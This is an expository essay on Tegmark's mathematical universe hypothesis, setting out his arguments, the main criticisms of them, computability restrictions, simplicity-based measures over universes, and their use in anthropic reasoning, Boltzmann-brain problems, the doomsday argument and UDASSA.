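# Tegmark's mathematical universe hypothesis and its use in anthropics and decision theory

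## What the hypothesis says and how Tegmark argues for it

The cosmologist Max Tegmark's mathematical universe hypothesis holds that the physical world is a mathematical structure, just as the integers are one, and that every other mathematical structure also exists physically. Most physicists would say that mathematics describes the world, rather than that the world is identical to a mathematical structure.

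The second half of the thesis has consequences outside physics. If every structure exists, beings with exactly your memories and perceptions may live in many of them, under different laws, and a disaster you prevent here may still happen in another world. This raises questions for anthropic reasoning, the study of what observers can infer from the fact that they exist and from where they find themselves, and for decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants.

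### Structures, birds and frogs

The fullest statement of the view comes from Tegmark (2007), in *The Mathematical Universe*. A mathematical structure, he writes there, is a set of abstract entities with relations between them, and the entities have no properties except those relations. His simplest example is the group with two elements, which he writes in three notations:

| Addition modulo two | Multiplication | Words |
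|---|---|---|
| 0 + 0 = 0 | e × e = e | even and even make even |
| 0 + 1 = 1 | e × a = a | even and odd make odd |
| 1 + 0 = 1 | a × e = a | odd and even make odd |
| 1 + 1 = 0 | a × a = e | odd and odd make even |

The columns differ only in their labels. The map f that sends 0 to e and 1 to a satisfies f(x + y) = f(x) × f(y) for all x and y. Such a map is an isomorphism, a one-to-one correspondence that preserves all the relations. Tegmark therefore counts one structure here with three descriptions, just as "four", "IV" and "cuatro" are three names for one number. The structure that is our world, if there is one, would be far more complicated, and he admits that nobody has found it.

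Tegmark distinguishes two ways of looking at a structure. A mathematician studies it from outside, which he calls the bird perspective, while an observer who is part of it sees it from inside, which he calls the frog perspective. In a world of point particles moving under Newton's gravity, the bird sees nothing move, because time is one of the structure's four dimensions and the structure contains the whole history. Each particle is a curve, which Tegmark compares to a strand of spaghetti. A particle at constant velocity is a straight, uncooked strand, and two particles orbiting each other form a double helix. The frog is a thick bundle of strands, tangled in a way that stores and processes information. It experiences the sequence of states along the bundle as the passage of time.

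Getting from the outside view to the inside view is hard, and Tegmark does not claim to have a general method. In *Is "the theory of everything" merely the ultimate ensemble theory?* (1998), he imagines a genie giving the dying Newton the equations of general relativity, with the notation explained, and wonders whether Newton would have seen how they generalise his own theory of gravity. The logician Bruno Marchal raised a different objection on the Everything List, an internet forum where Tegmark announced the 2007 paper. In the thread *A sequel to my 1996 "ultimate ensemble theory" paper* (2007), Marchal complained that the talk of birds and frogs assumes, without saying so, some identity between pieces of a structure and minds. That seems right. Tegmark believes that consciousness is the way information feels when it is processed, but this does not follow from the definition of a structure,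 and in Hut, Alford and Tegmark (2005), *On Math, Matter and Mind*, he grants that it is an unproven hypothesis.

The collection of all mathematical structures is the last of four kinds of multiverse, which Tegmark ranks by how much they vary:

- Level I: regions of our own space too distant for their light to have reached us, with the same laws and different initial conditions.
- Level II: regions that cosmic inflation, a burst of very rapid early expansion, has produced with different constants, particles or numbers of dimensions.
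- Level III: the other branches of the quantum wave function, as in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics.
- Level IV: other mathematical structures, with different fundamental equations.

Levels I to III of Tegmark's multiverse all lie inside a single mathematical structure. They depend on physical theories, and only Level IV depends on the mathematical universe hypothesis.

### Two claims, and how the case for them changed

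The claim that our world is a mathematical structure is separate from the claim that all mathematical structures exist physically. Someone could accept the first and still hold that only one structure is physically real.

The 1998 paper argues mainly for the second claim. Tegmark sorts theories of everything by whether they treat all, some or none of the mathematical structures as physically real, and adds a category for theories on which the world is not completely mathematical. He dismisses that last category in a sentence, as "somewhat of a resignation", and mostly argues for "all" over "some". In *Parallel Universes* (2003) he still lists the two claims as separate assumptions. In the 2007 paper he instead derives the first claim from the more widely held belief that an external world exists, and he then says that the second claim follows from the first.

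Tegmark's definition of a structure also changed. In 1998 a structure was a class of equivalent formal systems, meaning symbols with axioms and rules of inference, and mathematical existence meant freedom from contradiction, as it had for David Hilbert. By 2007 he treated entities and their relations as fundamental and formal systems as mere descriptions of them. The 2007 paper also suggests a restriction to structures with computable relations. Tegmark's popular book of 2014, *Our Mathematical Universe*, presents the argument from external reality to a wider public with little change to its logic. In *Defining the mathematical family tree with a minimal programming language*, Tegmark (2026) writes more guardedly of a physical system being described by a structure, "or optionally even being one", but that paper is about the organisation of mathematics and is hardly a retraction.

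### From external reality to a mathematical world

The 2007 argument has four steps.

1. There exists an external physical reality completely independent of humans. Tegmark calls this the external reality hypothesis.
2. A complete description of that reality must make sense to aliens or supercomputers that share none of our concepts, so it must be free of human "baggage".
3. Whatever has a baggage-free description is a mathematical structure.
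4. Isomorphic structures are identical. So external reality does not merely correspond to a structure; it is one.

Tegmark uses "baggage" for the words that connect equations to what people observe and intuitively understand. His extreme example is the Norse account of a giant tree, Yggdrasil, whose trunk supports the Earth. This account is all baggage, since it defines neither "tree" nor "Earth". One could replace "tree" with an arrangement of atoms, and the atoms with a state of a quantum field. Each replacement increases the share of the description made up of equations. The hypothesis is that this process can be completed, so that every remaining word is just a label.

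Few people will dispute the first step, though solipsists do, and so may adherents of the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics who think there is no reality without observation. The physicist Gil Jannes raises a subtler objection in *Some comments on "The Mathematical Universe"* (2009). He argues that the external world everyone accepts is the observable one, which we can act on and which acts on us. Tegmark begins with that world and ends by discarding its observable content as baggage. Tegmark answers that the content is recovered when one derives the frog's view from the bird's. If that derivation can succeed, Jannes has found no contradiction, but so far only a few first steps have been taken.

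The second step assumes, without saying so, that a complete description of reality exists. If reality is independent of us, that limits what a complete description could be like, but it doesn't follow that there is one. Piet Hut, who argues against Tegmark in their joint paper, expects physics to come arbitrarily close to understanding reality and leaves open whether any description could capture the result. His position is compatible with the external reality hypothesis.

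Another question is whether mathematics is itself free of human concepts. Jannes treats this as partly an empirical question and finds the evidence thin. Chimpanzees can learn to add digits, and a parrot has reportedly grasped something like zero, but no known non-human intelligence does advanced mathematics. Mark Alford, the third author of the 2005 paper, imagines aliens who "prove" Fermat's last theorem by checking millions of cases and see no point in our kind of rigour. Tegmark replies that explorers may pick different streets but the street map is the same, so they will all come upon the integers wherever they start. I think he is right if he means only that the two-element group has the same multiplication table whoever looks at it, though which structures people find interesting depends on the people. But his reply assumes that structures are there to be found, which Jannes denies.

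The third step of the argument is the weakest. In *Our Mathematical Universe?* (2014), a review of Tegmark's book, the philosopher of physics Jeremy Butterfield accepts almost everything that leads up to it. He grants that there is an external reality, that it has a description free of subjective ingredients, and even, as a self-described reluctant Platonist, that all pure mathematical structures exist. But he argues that this shows only that the world *instantiates* a pure structure, not that it is one. His family, for example, instantiates the property of being more than two in number and could serve as the base set of a group with six elements, but it is not a number or a group. Physics describes charge, mass and density, while a pure structure contains no physical quantities, and a thing with content cannot be identical to a thing without it. Butterfield says that moving from "the world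 is a structure" in the applied sense to the same claim in the pure sense is the fallacy of equivocation.

Tegmark answered this in 2007. Suppose the universe consists of stuff that a structure describes perfectly, but the stuff also has properties that no abstract description can express. Those properties would have no observable effects, so Tegmark calls them "bells and whistles" and argues that a scientist should drop them.

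Butterfield replies by defending quidditism, the doctrine that at least some properties have a nature over and above their relations to other properties. He imagines flipping every charge in a collection of charged particles, so that +3 coulombs becomes −3 and −2 becomes +2. In the theory he considers, the flipped collection behaves as a mirror image of the original, and the web of laws is unchanged. He says it is still a different state of affairs. If so, there is more to negative charge than its place in the web. He does not call the example conclusive, and it isn't, because if every charge in the universe were flipped, its inhabitants would notice nothing. Someone who shares Tegmark's outlook will deny that there are two states. Tegmark himself writes that when a symmetry exchanges two elements, no property can distinguish them.

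But Butterfield does not need the example to be conclusive. Tegmark claimed that realism about the external world *implies* a mathematical universe, and the implication fails if a non-relational property could exist independently of humans. The external reality hypothesis plainly allows this. The word "baggage" conflates being free of human concepts with being free of everything except relations. If one adds the premise that physical things have only relational properties, the conclusion follows almost at once. The support for that premise is economy, a dislike of undetectable extras, which is a respectable motive but weaker than a proof from realism. That dislike is also a little odd in a theory that posits undetectable universes. Tegmark would say that those are predictions of a theory we can test in other ways, as black hole interiors are predictions of general relativity.

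Jannes offers his own example of physical content that the mathematics doesn't capture, but the example fails. A harmonic and an anharmonic oscillator with one degree of freedom are different physical systems, yet a suitable change of coordinates gives both the same description: one conserved quantity P, and a second variable Q that grows steadily with time. Jannes himself notes that this generally doesn't work for oscillators in two or more dimensions. The more important problem is that it works only because the description leaves out everything the oscillator interacts with. If the description includes the spring, the ruler and the clock, the two systems differ in their relations.

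The fourth step is harmless as a rule about mathematics, since Tegmark defines structures so that isomorphic ones are identical. The problem is applying it to the physical world. *Refuting the Metaphysics of Wolfram and Tegmark* (2024) quotes a passage from the 2014 book that pairs every entity in reality with one in a structure, such as a particular electric-field strength with a particular number, and concludes that reality then meets the definition of being that structure. But the stations of a railway can also be paired with the dots on a diagram, and the railway is still not a diagram, because it has properties besides its layout. The fourth step therefore works only for someone who has already accepted the third.

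Chen (2024), in *Univalence and Ontic Structuralism*, proposes a logical framework for science in which all isomorphic structures, including physical ones, are identical. Chen lists the resulting collapse of physical structure into mathematical structure among the objections such a view must answer, whereas Tegmark welcomes it as his conclusion.

### The usefulness of mathematics

Tegmark offers separate evidence for the first claim. The physicist Eugene Wigner called the enormous usefulness of mathematics in natural science "something bordering on the mysterious". Tegmark argues that this usefulness is explained if the world is a mathematical structure. Successful theories are then "mathematics approximating mathematics", and they work because simple structures can approximate aspects of a more complex one. He also predicts that physicists will keep finding mathematical regularities, and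 points out that the standard model of particle physics took shape after Wigner wrote.

Jannes thinks the flexibility of mathematics would explain its success in physics equally well. People also apply differential equations to economies and populations, though hardly anyone supposes that these are made of equations, and people will keep finding new uses for a sufficiently flexible language. This argument may give too little weight to the precision of physics, which is much more impressive than that of economics. Still, the success of mathematics is evidence only against the idea that nature is at bottom indescribable. It doesn't favor Tegmark's claim that the world is a mathematical structure over Butterfield's view that the world instantiates one, because we would see the same regularities either way. The same objection applies to *Quantum Field Theory Between Rigor and Pragmatism* (2025),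 which finds support for Tegmark in the way certain symmetry groups fix how particles interact.

### Why these equations?

The case for the second claim starts from a question that Tegmark credits to the physicist John Archibald Wheeler. If physicists one day find the final equations, why these equations and not others? If only some structures are physically real, there is a fundamental, unexplained division between those that are and those that aren't. It would be unexplained, for example, why there is a world where the proton is about 1836 times as heavy as the electron but none where the ratio is 1996, or why there is one with three dimensions of space and one of time but none with seventeen and five. Tegmark instead proposes "mathematical democracy", in which all structures exist in the same sense. There is then no selection to explain, and the final equations specify only where we live,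 "like a multiversal telephone number".

On its own, the argument shows only that the alternative would be unsatisfying, and it could still be true as a brute fact. Tegmark acknowledged in 1998 that a "some but not all" theory might turn out to be correct, which would be "perhaps disappointing". The argument is much stronger for someone who already accepts the first claim. If our world is just a mathematical structure, nothing extra could make it physical and leave other structures merely mathematical, and observers in those structures will find their worlds as solid as we find ours. Butterfield agrees that the mathematical universe hypothesis and Platonism about pure mathematics together imply Level IV, but he rejects the hypothesis, and Jannes rejects both.

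The closest view in philosophy is David Lewis's modal realism, which holds that every way a world could be is a way that some world is, and that all these worlds are as real as ours. For Lewis, "actual" works like "here" and picks out whichever world the speaker is in, much as Tegmark's telephone number does. Tegmark describes his own view as Lewis's in mathematical terms. Unlike Tegmark's worlds, however, Lewis's are concrete things that can have intrinsic qualities, so two of them could in principle share all their relations and still differ in those qualities.

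Don Page, a cosmologist, considers Level IV to be "logical nonsense". In *Predictions and Tests of Multiverse Theories* (2006), he argues that different structures can contradict each other. Spacetime might exist according to one and not according to another, and both cannot describe reality. Tegmark successfully replies that only statements can contradict each other, and structures are not statements. A structure that contains spacetime can exist alongside one that lacks it, much as a group with two elements exists alongside a group with three. Page also insists that one unique structure must describe ultimate reality, and Tegmark can nearly agree. Any two structures can be combined into one by putting all their entities into a single set, keeping the old relations and adding none between the two parts. An observer in either part could never tell. This works for any finite number of structures,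 but infinite collections are harder.

Another complaint is that a theory on which everything exists explains everything and therefore nothing. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) asks whether Tegmark has replaced the god of the gaps with a "mathematics-of-the-gaps". Tegmark answers that much of what people can imagine is not a mathematical structure. For example, without the connotations of its words, "God created Adam and Eve" describes only a set of three elements in which the first bears some relation to the other two, and nothing in that structure corresponds to omnipotence. Level IV therefore excludes a great deal, but Tegmark's reply doesn't settle whether it excludes enough to make any observation more likely than another.

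Saying that all mathematical structures exist does not answer Wheeler's question of why these equations exist and not others as fully as it seems to, because the answer depends on what counts as a structure. *On Conway's Numbers and Games, the Von Neumann Universe* (2025) calls Tegmark's definition of a structure unsatisfactory and suggests two replacements. Under the first, structures are pure sets, which are built up from the empty set alone. Under the second, they are the objects and morphisms of every category, roughly all kinds of mathematical object together with the maps between them. These definitions give different totalities, so someone who asked Wheeler's question can now ask why this totality exists and not another.

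## Which structures exist and how to weight them

If we settle what counts as a structure and all structures exist, we would expect to live in a fairly typical universe among those that contain observers. Tegmark's hypothesis cannot predict much without an expectation like this. But "typical" has no meaning until we assign weights to the universes, and if there are infinitely many universes, the weights cannot all be equal.

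If infinitely many universes, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, all had the same probability, their probabilities couldn't add up to one. The total would be infinite if that probability were above zero, and zero if it were zero. The computer engineer Wei Dai made the same point about observers in *Re: reasoning under computational limitations* (1999), a message to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Dai wrote that a universe may contain infinitely many observers, but that you can't be equally likely to be any of them.

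In *Highlights From The Comments On Tegmark's Mathematical Universe* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), Scott Alexander relays a reader's illustration of why you can't draw a positive whole number at random with every number equally likely. If you could make two such draws and looked at the first number, only finitely many numbers would be smaller and infinitely many would be larger, so you should be certain that the second is larger. But if you looked at the second number first, the same reasoning would make you certain that the first is larger, and you can't be right both times.

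Unequal weights avoid the paradox. If the first universe on a list gets a weight of 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8, and so on, the weights add up to one. This leaves open which universe should come first. It also assumes that the universes can be put in a list, which is false if every structure that mathematicians study is a universe.

### The computable universe hypothesis

In 2007 Tegmark proposed a restriction that would make such a list possible. According to his computable universe hypothesis, programs that are guaranteed to halt can compute all the relations of the structure we live in. His main motive was a worry, also raised by the cosmologist Vilenkin and others, about Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Gödel proved that if a program can list a consistent set of axioms for arithmetic, some arithmetical statements can be neither proved nor refuted from those axioms. He also proved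 that such axioms, if strong enough, cannot establish their own consistency. If mathematical existence is freedom from contradiction, nobody can be quite sure that the structures used in physics exist.

Mark Alford raised a related objection in his debate with Tegmark and Hut. According to the blog Rationally Speaking (2013), Alford argued that mathematics cannot both be "out there" and consist of formal systems, and Tegmark replied that perhaps only Gödel-complete structures exist physically. The objection has more force against Tegmark's 1998 definition of structures as classes of formal systems than against his later one, because incompleteness is a property of axioms. On the usual view, the whole numbers with addition and multiplication are a single definite structure in which every arithmetical statement is true or false, even though no program can list axioms that settle them all.

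Tegmark nevertheless looked for something in the structures themselves that corresponds to Gödel's undecidable statements, and found it in relations that no halting program can compute. The standard example is the halting problem, where H(m, n) is 1 if program number m eventually halts on input n and 0 if it runs forever. If some program could compute H, one could write another program that takes a number n, computes H(n, n), and then loops forever if the answer is 1 and halts if it is 0. Given its own number as input, this new program would halt if and only if it didn't halt, so no program computes H.

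Tegmark arranges the candidates for existence on a ladder, which he repeats in simpler form in his 2026 paper:

| Kind of structure | Example | Can a program compute its relations? |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | The group with two elements | Yes, from a lookup table |
| Computable | The whole numbers, with a function that gives the next prime after n | Yes, because there is always another prime to find |
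| Defined by computations that may not halt | The whole numbers, with the function H | Not for every input |
| Uncountable | The real numbers, with the function that doubles x | No, because a typical real number has infinitely many digits and the program could never finish reading it |

Under the computable universe hypothesis, the structures in the first two rows exist. Tegmark also mentions a stricter version in which only finite structures exist. In 2026 he declined to say which structures qualify.

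Restricting the hypothesis to computable structures has two advantages. First, each computable structure has a finite description, which one can read as a whole number, so there are only countably many of them. Second, the collection of all computable structures needs infinitely many basic relations, so it isn't itself a computable structure and doesn't contain itself. This avoids paradoxes like Bertrand Russell's, about the set of all sets that don't contain themselves.

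Computability protects against undecidability less than Tegmark suggests. He writes that a computable universe has no undecidable physical aspects. But Conway's Game of Life is computable and still raises undecidable questions. It is a grid of cells that are live or dead, where each cell's next state depends only on its current state and on how many of its eight neighbours are live. Each step is easy to compute. Yet Life patterns can carry out any computation, so no program can always tell whether a given pattern will ever appear, and an inhabitant of the grid might care about the answer. Tegmark could reply that such facts are not among the structure's defining relations. By that standard, however, Gödel's incompleteness theorems would pose no problem for ordinary arithmetic either, because addition and multiplication are computable.

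The main drawback of this restriction is that almost every successful theory in physics uses real or complex numbers. Tegmark considers replacing them with algebraic numbers, which are the solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients. There are only countably many of these, and programs can add, multiply and compare them. But the integral of an algebraic function need not be algebraic, which "wreaks havoc" with the differential equations of classical physics. The alternative is to treat the continuum as an approximation to something discrete, just as the equations for sound treat air as smooth although it consists of atoms. Tegmark notes in 2026 that no measurement has reached a relative precision better than about one part in 10²², so no experiment has needed a true real number. The restriction is therefore compatible with what we observe, but physicists still lack a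 fully workable discrete theory.

The restriction also weakens Tegmark's answer to Wheeler. Tegmark had objected to an unexplained division between structures that exist physically and structures that don't, and he now makes such a division himself. He guesses that everything he excludes is undefined, so no actual structure is left out. Some finitist mathematicians, such as Leopold Kronecker, would agree with him about the real numbers, but most mathematicians consider them well defined.

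The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed an ensemble that is easy to confuse with Tegmark's. In *on formally describable universes and measures* (2000), a post on the Everything List, he assumes that a program computes the history of our universe. Tegmark requires only that programs can define a structure's relations, not that they produce its history step by step or that anyone runs them. Schmidhuber's ensemble also includes some programs that never halt, as long as each bit of their output eventually stops changing.

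Schmidhuber and Tegmark also disagree about chance. Schmidhuber suggests a "speed prior", under which the total probability of all universes that an optimal search has not computed by time t is proportional to 1/t. He infers that whatever looks random in our world is the output of a short, fast program. Tegmark thinks that things look random to us because we don't know which of many copies of ourselves we are.

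### Weights that favour simplicity

Tegmark tentatively suggests writing each structure as a string of bits and giving a string of n bits the weight 2⁻ⁿ, the chance of producing it with n coin tosses. The sum of the weights is finite only if no string in the code is the beginning of another. If every string were allowed, the 2ⁿ strings of each length would have a total weight of 1, so the sum over all lengths would be infinite.

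The universal distribution applies the same idea to programs. Choose a universal computer U, one that can run any program, and arrange its programs so that none is the beginning of another. The weight of an output x is then

m(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p that make U output x,

where |p| is the length of p in bits. This is the probability that U outputs x when coin tosses supply its program. It is equal, up to a constant factor, to 2^(−K(x)), where K(x) is the length of the shortest program for x, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. No program can compute these weights exactly, since that would require solving the halting problem. This is awkward for anyone who rejects uncomputable relations as undefined.

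One reason to focus on simplicity rather than some other property is that it can hardly fail to matter. Schmidhuber proves that any describable measure must assign low probabilities to universes without short descriptions. In an infinite list of universes whose weights add up to one, only finitely many can weigh more than any given amount, so all universes with long enough descriptions must have low weights. But this doesn't determine which of any two particular universes weighs more.

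If one universe's shortest program on a universal computer U has 100 bits and another's has 120, the first universe outweighs the second by a factor of about 2²⁰, or roughly a million. Another universal computer, V, can run any program for U if it first reads an interpreter, a program that imitates U. If the interpreter has 100 bits, a universe's shortest program is at most 100 bits longer on V than on U, so switching to V lowers its weight by a factor of at most 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. If U can also imitate V with a 100-bit interpreter, the switch raises no weight by more than the same factor. Changes within these limits can easily reverse the order of the two universes.

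The choice of computer matters little to someone predicting a long series of observations, because the total error it causes has a fixed limit, and with enough data two reasonable choices lead to nearly the same predictions. But it is hard to say which choices are reasonable. Alexander imagines a compression scheme in which the single bit 1 stands for the Harry Potter universe, which makes that universe the simplest thing in existence. We can't reject the scheme for being complicated, because measuring its complexity also requires a language, and there is no hardware underneath reality to supply one.

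In *This review of Max Tegmark's book also occurs infinitely often* (2014), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson also asks what share of Level IV belongs to universes that contain one cube and nothing else. Answering requires choosing a programming language and deciding whether a cube has faces or only edges and corners, and whether two programs for the same cube describe one universe or two. Tegmark had noticed a version of this last problem. No general method can determine whether two programs define the same function, so it may matter whether equivalent descriptions count once or separately.

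Tegmark's 2026 paper introduces MLISP, a language with nine one-character commands that can define many structures in very short programs; subtraction takes eight characters. The paper doesn't use program length to weight universes, and it leaves open whether each structure has a simplest description. Anyone who did weight universes by MLISP program length would still have to justify choosing MLISP over other languages. Minimality wouldn't justify it, because Tegmark has another version with only seven commands. He prefers the nine-command version because its programs tend to be slightly shorter and easier to read. An MLISP interpreter written in MLISP takes 195 characters, or about 600 bits. If translating between MLISP and a rival language takes a program of similar length, the choice of language could shift weights by a factor of up to 2⁶⁰⁰.

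One could pick a language and treat it as part of the theory. Dai suggested something similar in 1999 for specifying an observer's position in an infinite universe. The theory would include a preferred point, such as the Big Bang, which is somewhat arbitrary, as physical constants are. Picking a language is sensible, but a choice of language is a free parameter, so Tegmark would lose an advantage he claims for Level IV, that it has no free parameters and takes zero bits to specify.

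### Whether the hypothesis can be tested

Tegmark argued in 1998 that observers can exist only in a universe with three dimensions of space and one of time, which would explain why we find ourselves in one. In n dimensions of space, gravity and the electric force between two bodies weaken with distance r as 1/r^(n−1). If n is greater than three, planets have no stable orbits and atoms have no stable states. If n is less than three, general relativity gives no gravitational attraction between separate masses, and there may be too little room for anything as intricate as a nervous system. With no time dimension, or more than one, an observer could not use the equations of physics to predict events from nearby data.

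These are good arguments about worlds whose equations resemble ours, but Level IV also contains worlds with quite different equations. Conway's Game of Life, for example, has only two dimensions of space, and Alexander's original post, *Tegmark's Mathematical Universe Defeats Most Proofs Of God's Existence* (2025), offers it as a world that might contain conscious beings.

Tegmark predicted that physicists will keep finding mathematical regularities. In 2007 he also predicted that our universe will prove typical of those with observers like us. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit rejects both predictions in a 2014 blog review of Tegmark's book. He points out that the first follows from the idea that physical laws are mathematical, whether or not other structures exist. The second requires a measure, and Woit thinks that the obvious one, counting structures, gives the wrong answer. Complicated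 structures outnumber simple ones, so we should expect our laws to be as complicated as possible, but they are remarkably simple.

Tegmark agrees that the second prediction can't be rigorously tested until there is a measure. He cites early calculations according to which our universe has fairly typical amounts of dark matter, dark energy and neutrinos, though he calls their assumptions questionable. The calculations also vary only a few quantities within known physics, so we can't learn much from them about a collection of all mathematical structures.

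Aaronson calls the hypothesis "devoid of content" and complains that Tegmark can fit it to whatever laws of physics we find. Elegant laws would show that the universe is mathematical, and ugly, arbitrary ones would show that ours is a random pick from the laws that permit life. The complaint is fair against the hypothesis as Tegmark states it. Weighting structures by simplicity would answer it, because the simplest laws that allow observers would then get most of the weight, and needlessly complicated laws would count as evidence against the theory. Alexander's version uses this weighting, and he counts the simplicity of physics as a point in its favour.

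But the improved theory may have trouble explaining why we don't live in a simpler universe. Tegmark estimates that it takes about 1,000 bits to specify the physics of our own space, with its 32 measured constants. The rule of Life is far shorter, and a short program can also generate a grid that somewhere contains every finite starting pattern. If Life can contain observers, as Alexander supposes, we might expect to live in something like it. Perhaps our true laws are much shorter than they look. Tegmark guesses that about 100 bits would be enough if a deeper theory generates the constants. Or perhaps observers in Life are so rare that its short description doesn't make up for it. Nobody knows, but further work on physics and on simple artificial worlds could make these questions more precise.

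One of Alexander's readers objects that this kind of theory would have stopped science if earlier physicists had believed it. Soon after the neutron was discovered in 1932, physicists could have said that the neutron and proton have similar masses because otherwise there would be no chemistry and no observers, and they might never have looked for quarks. Alexander replies that a theory that favours simple laws gives people a reason to keep looking, because one rule that explains several facts is simpler than a separate rule for each. This is a good reply, but it relies entirely on the simplicity weighting.

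### Induction and Boltzmann brains

In a response to Alexander's post, which Alexander quotes at length in his follow-up, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that Tegmark's view destroys induction, our practice of expecting the future to resemble the past. Infinitely many structures match our world up to this moment and turn to jello a second later. Mathematicians compare the sizes of infinite sets by cardinality, which treats two sets as the same size if their members can be paired off. By this measure, worlds that carry on as normal need not outnumber worlds that turn to jello, so cardinality does not support the claim Tegmark's defenders want to make, that jello worlds are rare.

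Bentham's Bulldog illustrates the point with infinitely many galaxies, each containing ten billion people with true beliefs and one who is deceived. Deceived people seem rare in this arrangement. Suppose the deceived people from the first 100 trillion galaxies all moved into the first galaxy, those from the next 100 trillion into the second, and so on. Every galaxy would then have 100 trillion deceived people and only ten billion others, even though the people and their beliefs would be the same as before. The apparent frequency of deception depends on where people are located, so Bentham's Bulldog concludes that you can't use that frequency to work out how likely you are to be deceived.

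Alexander replies that this argument would prove too much. If there are infinitely many worlds, then by cardinality there are as many people who are the tallest in their world as people who aren't, which seems to give you an even chance of being the tallest in yours. The same reasoning applies to being the richest, or to any other superlative. Your chance of holding none of ten such titles would then be about one in a thousand, yet almost everyone you meet holds none. Anyone who believes in infinitely many people therefore needs a measure other than cardinality. Bentham's Bulldog does believe in them, so it is unfair to call the simplicity weighting an ad hoc addition to Tegmark's theory.

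Alexander is right about cardinality. A line one centimetre long has as many points as a line one metre long, but a dart thrown at random at the longer line is still unlikely to hit a particular centimetre of it. He shows that everyone needs some measure, but not that it must be the one that favours simplicity.

If we grant Tegmark that measure, it supports induction fairly well. A world that follows our laws until a particular second and then turns to jello needs a longer program, because the program must specify both the second and the change. Our universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old, and picking out one of those seconds takes about 59 bits. A world that turns to jello in the next second will therefore usually have less than a billionth of a billionth of the weight of a world that keeps following our laws. But this advantage disappears in a language that has a one-bit symbol for "follow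 the laws until now, then turn to jello". Whether Tegmark's view supports induction therefore depends on the choice of language, and how to make that choice is still unsolved.

Bentham's Bulldog has another response. According to *Breaking The Fourth Wall*, a theist in an infinite world can reason that God loves people and would not want them to be generally deceived, even if reliable reasoners don't outnumber unreliable ones. This implies that equal numbers don't undermine induction if one has some other reason to trust it. For Tegmark's defenders, that reason would have to be the measure.

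Boltzmann brains cause a different problem. In *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*, Janssen (2026) explains that a universe whose expansion keeps accelerating will be empty but still very slightly warm long after the stars have burned out and the black holes have evaporated. Very rarely, a random fluctuation in that warmth produces a brain with false memories of a life on a planet. The brain almost always vanishes at once. About 120 billion humans have lived so far, while the empty future may produce infinitely many such brains, so on the most straightforward count you should expect to be one of them. Cosmologists have not agreed on how to avoid this result, which is part of what they call the measure problem.

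Tegmark uses this problem to test whether we could live in a given structure. One example is the structure that consists of all solutions to the equations of a classical field theory. Almost all those solutions are disordered, so almost all the observers in them are short-lived brains of this kind. We see a stable, orderly world, so Tegmark concludes that we don't live in that structure. This is the clearest case in which his approach rules out a structure, though it relies on a notion of "almost all" that he admits is hard to define when volumes are infinite.

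The philosopher Nevin Climenhaga, commenting on Alexander's post, uses the same reasoning to argue against Level IV as a whole. Very few universes have the right constants for life to evolve, but many of the others could produce an occasional brain by chance. If life-permitting universes are rare enough, these chance brains will outweigh evolved ones, and Climenhaga doubts that any principled simplicity weighting would prevent this.

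Alexander answers with a rough calculation. He assumes one Boltzmann brain per 10⁵⁰⁰ years, so a universe about as old as ours has a 10⁻⁴⁹⁰ chance of having produced one so far. He then assumes that one universe in 10²²⁹ permits life and that each of these has 10¹⁰ ordinary observers. The average is then 10⁻²¹⁹ ordinary observers per universe, so they outnumber the brains by a factor of about 10²⁷¹. Alexander calls both of his main inputs "extremely made up", and the result holds only because he counts just the observers that appear while universes are young. Over a long enough period, Boltzmann brains would outnumber ordinary observers even in our own universe.

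He regards that as a general paradox about infinity, which a believer in a single eternal universe faces too. This is true, but his version of the simplicity weighting can't solve it, because it applies to whole universes, and here the ordinary observers and the brains live in the same one. Separating them requires weights for individual observers.

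## How an observer should reason about where they are

The Everything List, the forum where Tegmark announced his 2007 paper, began as a place to discuss such weights. Wei Dai founded it on 15 January 1998 with a message, *ANNOUNCE* (1998), inviting people to discuss the idea that all possible universes exist. He asked what the set of all possible universes is, and what prior is reasonable for the universe one is in. He also asked whether we should expect, before observing anything, that our universe contains many observers, perhaps infinitely many; why we believe that the past and the future are both non-random, but that the future is more random; and how we should predict the future and "postdict" the past.

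Dai suggested three papers to start from. Tegmark's 1998 paper and Jürgen Schmidhuber's *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* are about which universes exist. Nick Bostrom's *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* is about what you can infer from your place among other observers.

### Whom to count

The doomsday argument goes roughly as follows. Suppose you think the total number of humans who will ever live is equally likely to be 200 billion, which is less than twice the number so far, or 200 trillion. If you reason as though you were a random human from that total, your exact place in the birth order is a thousand times more likely if the total is 200 billion. The odds therefore shift from even to a thousand to one in favour of an early end.

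The rule behind this, which Bostrom calls the self-sampling assumption, is that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class. The argument works only if people born in the far future belong to that class. Someone who counts only people born before the year 2100 doesn't get this result, and someone who also counts chimpanzees, aliens or simulated people gets a different one. This is the reference-class problem, and you can't solve it by observation, because every class that includes you is compatible with what you see.

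It also matters whether you count people or moments. If 1,000 people live for one year each and 100 people live for 80 years each, a random person has a 91% chance of being short-lived, but a random year of life has only an 11% chance of belonging to a short-lived person.

### UDASSA

Hal Finney, a programmer who often wrote on the List, proposed an answer in *UD + ASSA* (2005) and in *Summary of UDASSA*, a version with added definitions. He credits the ideas behind it to Dai, Schmidhuber and Tegmark, among others. The theory gives a weight to everything, so that nobody has to begin by choosing a class of observers:

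1. Only information patterns exist, and each is a string of bits. Universes, numbers and programs are patterns, and so is an observer-moment, a slice of experience too short to contain any noticeable change.
2. The universal distribution gives each pattern its weight, to which every program of n bits that outputs the pattern adds 2⁻ⁿ.
3. You should reason as if a random draw with these weights had picked your present observer-moment. This is the absolute self-selection assumption.

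Finney admits that, taken literally, this suggests you might have been a table or the number 3. He therefore considers only patterns similar to us in nature and complexity, which brings back a reference class, though a vague one. A better reply is that you can rule out being a table as soon as you notice that you are thinking. You then only have to ask which of the observer-moments that match your experience is yours. But this reply leaves unexplained why you are an observer at all.

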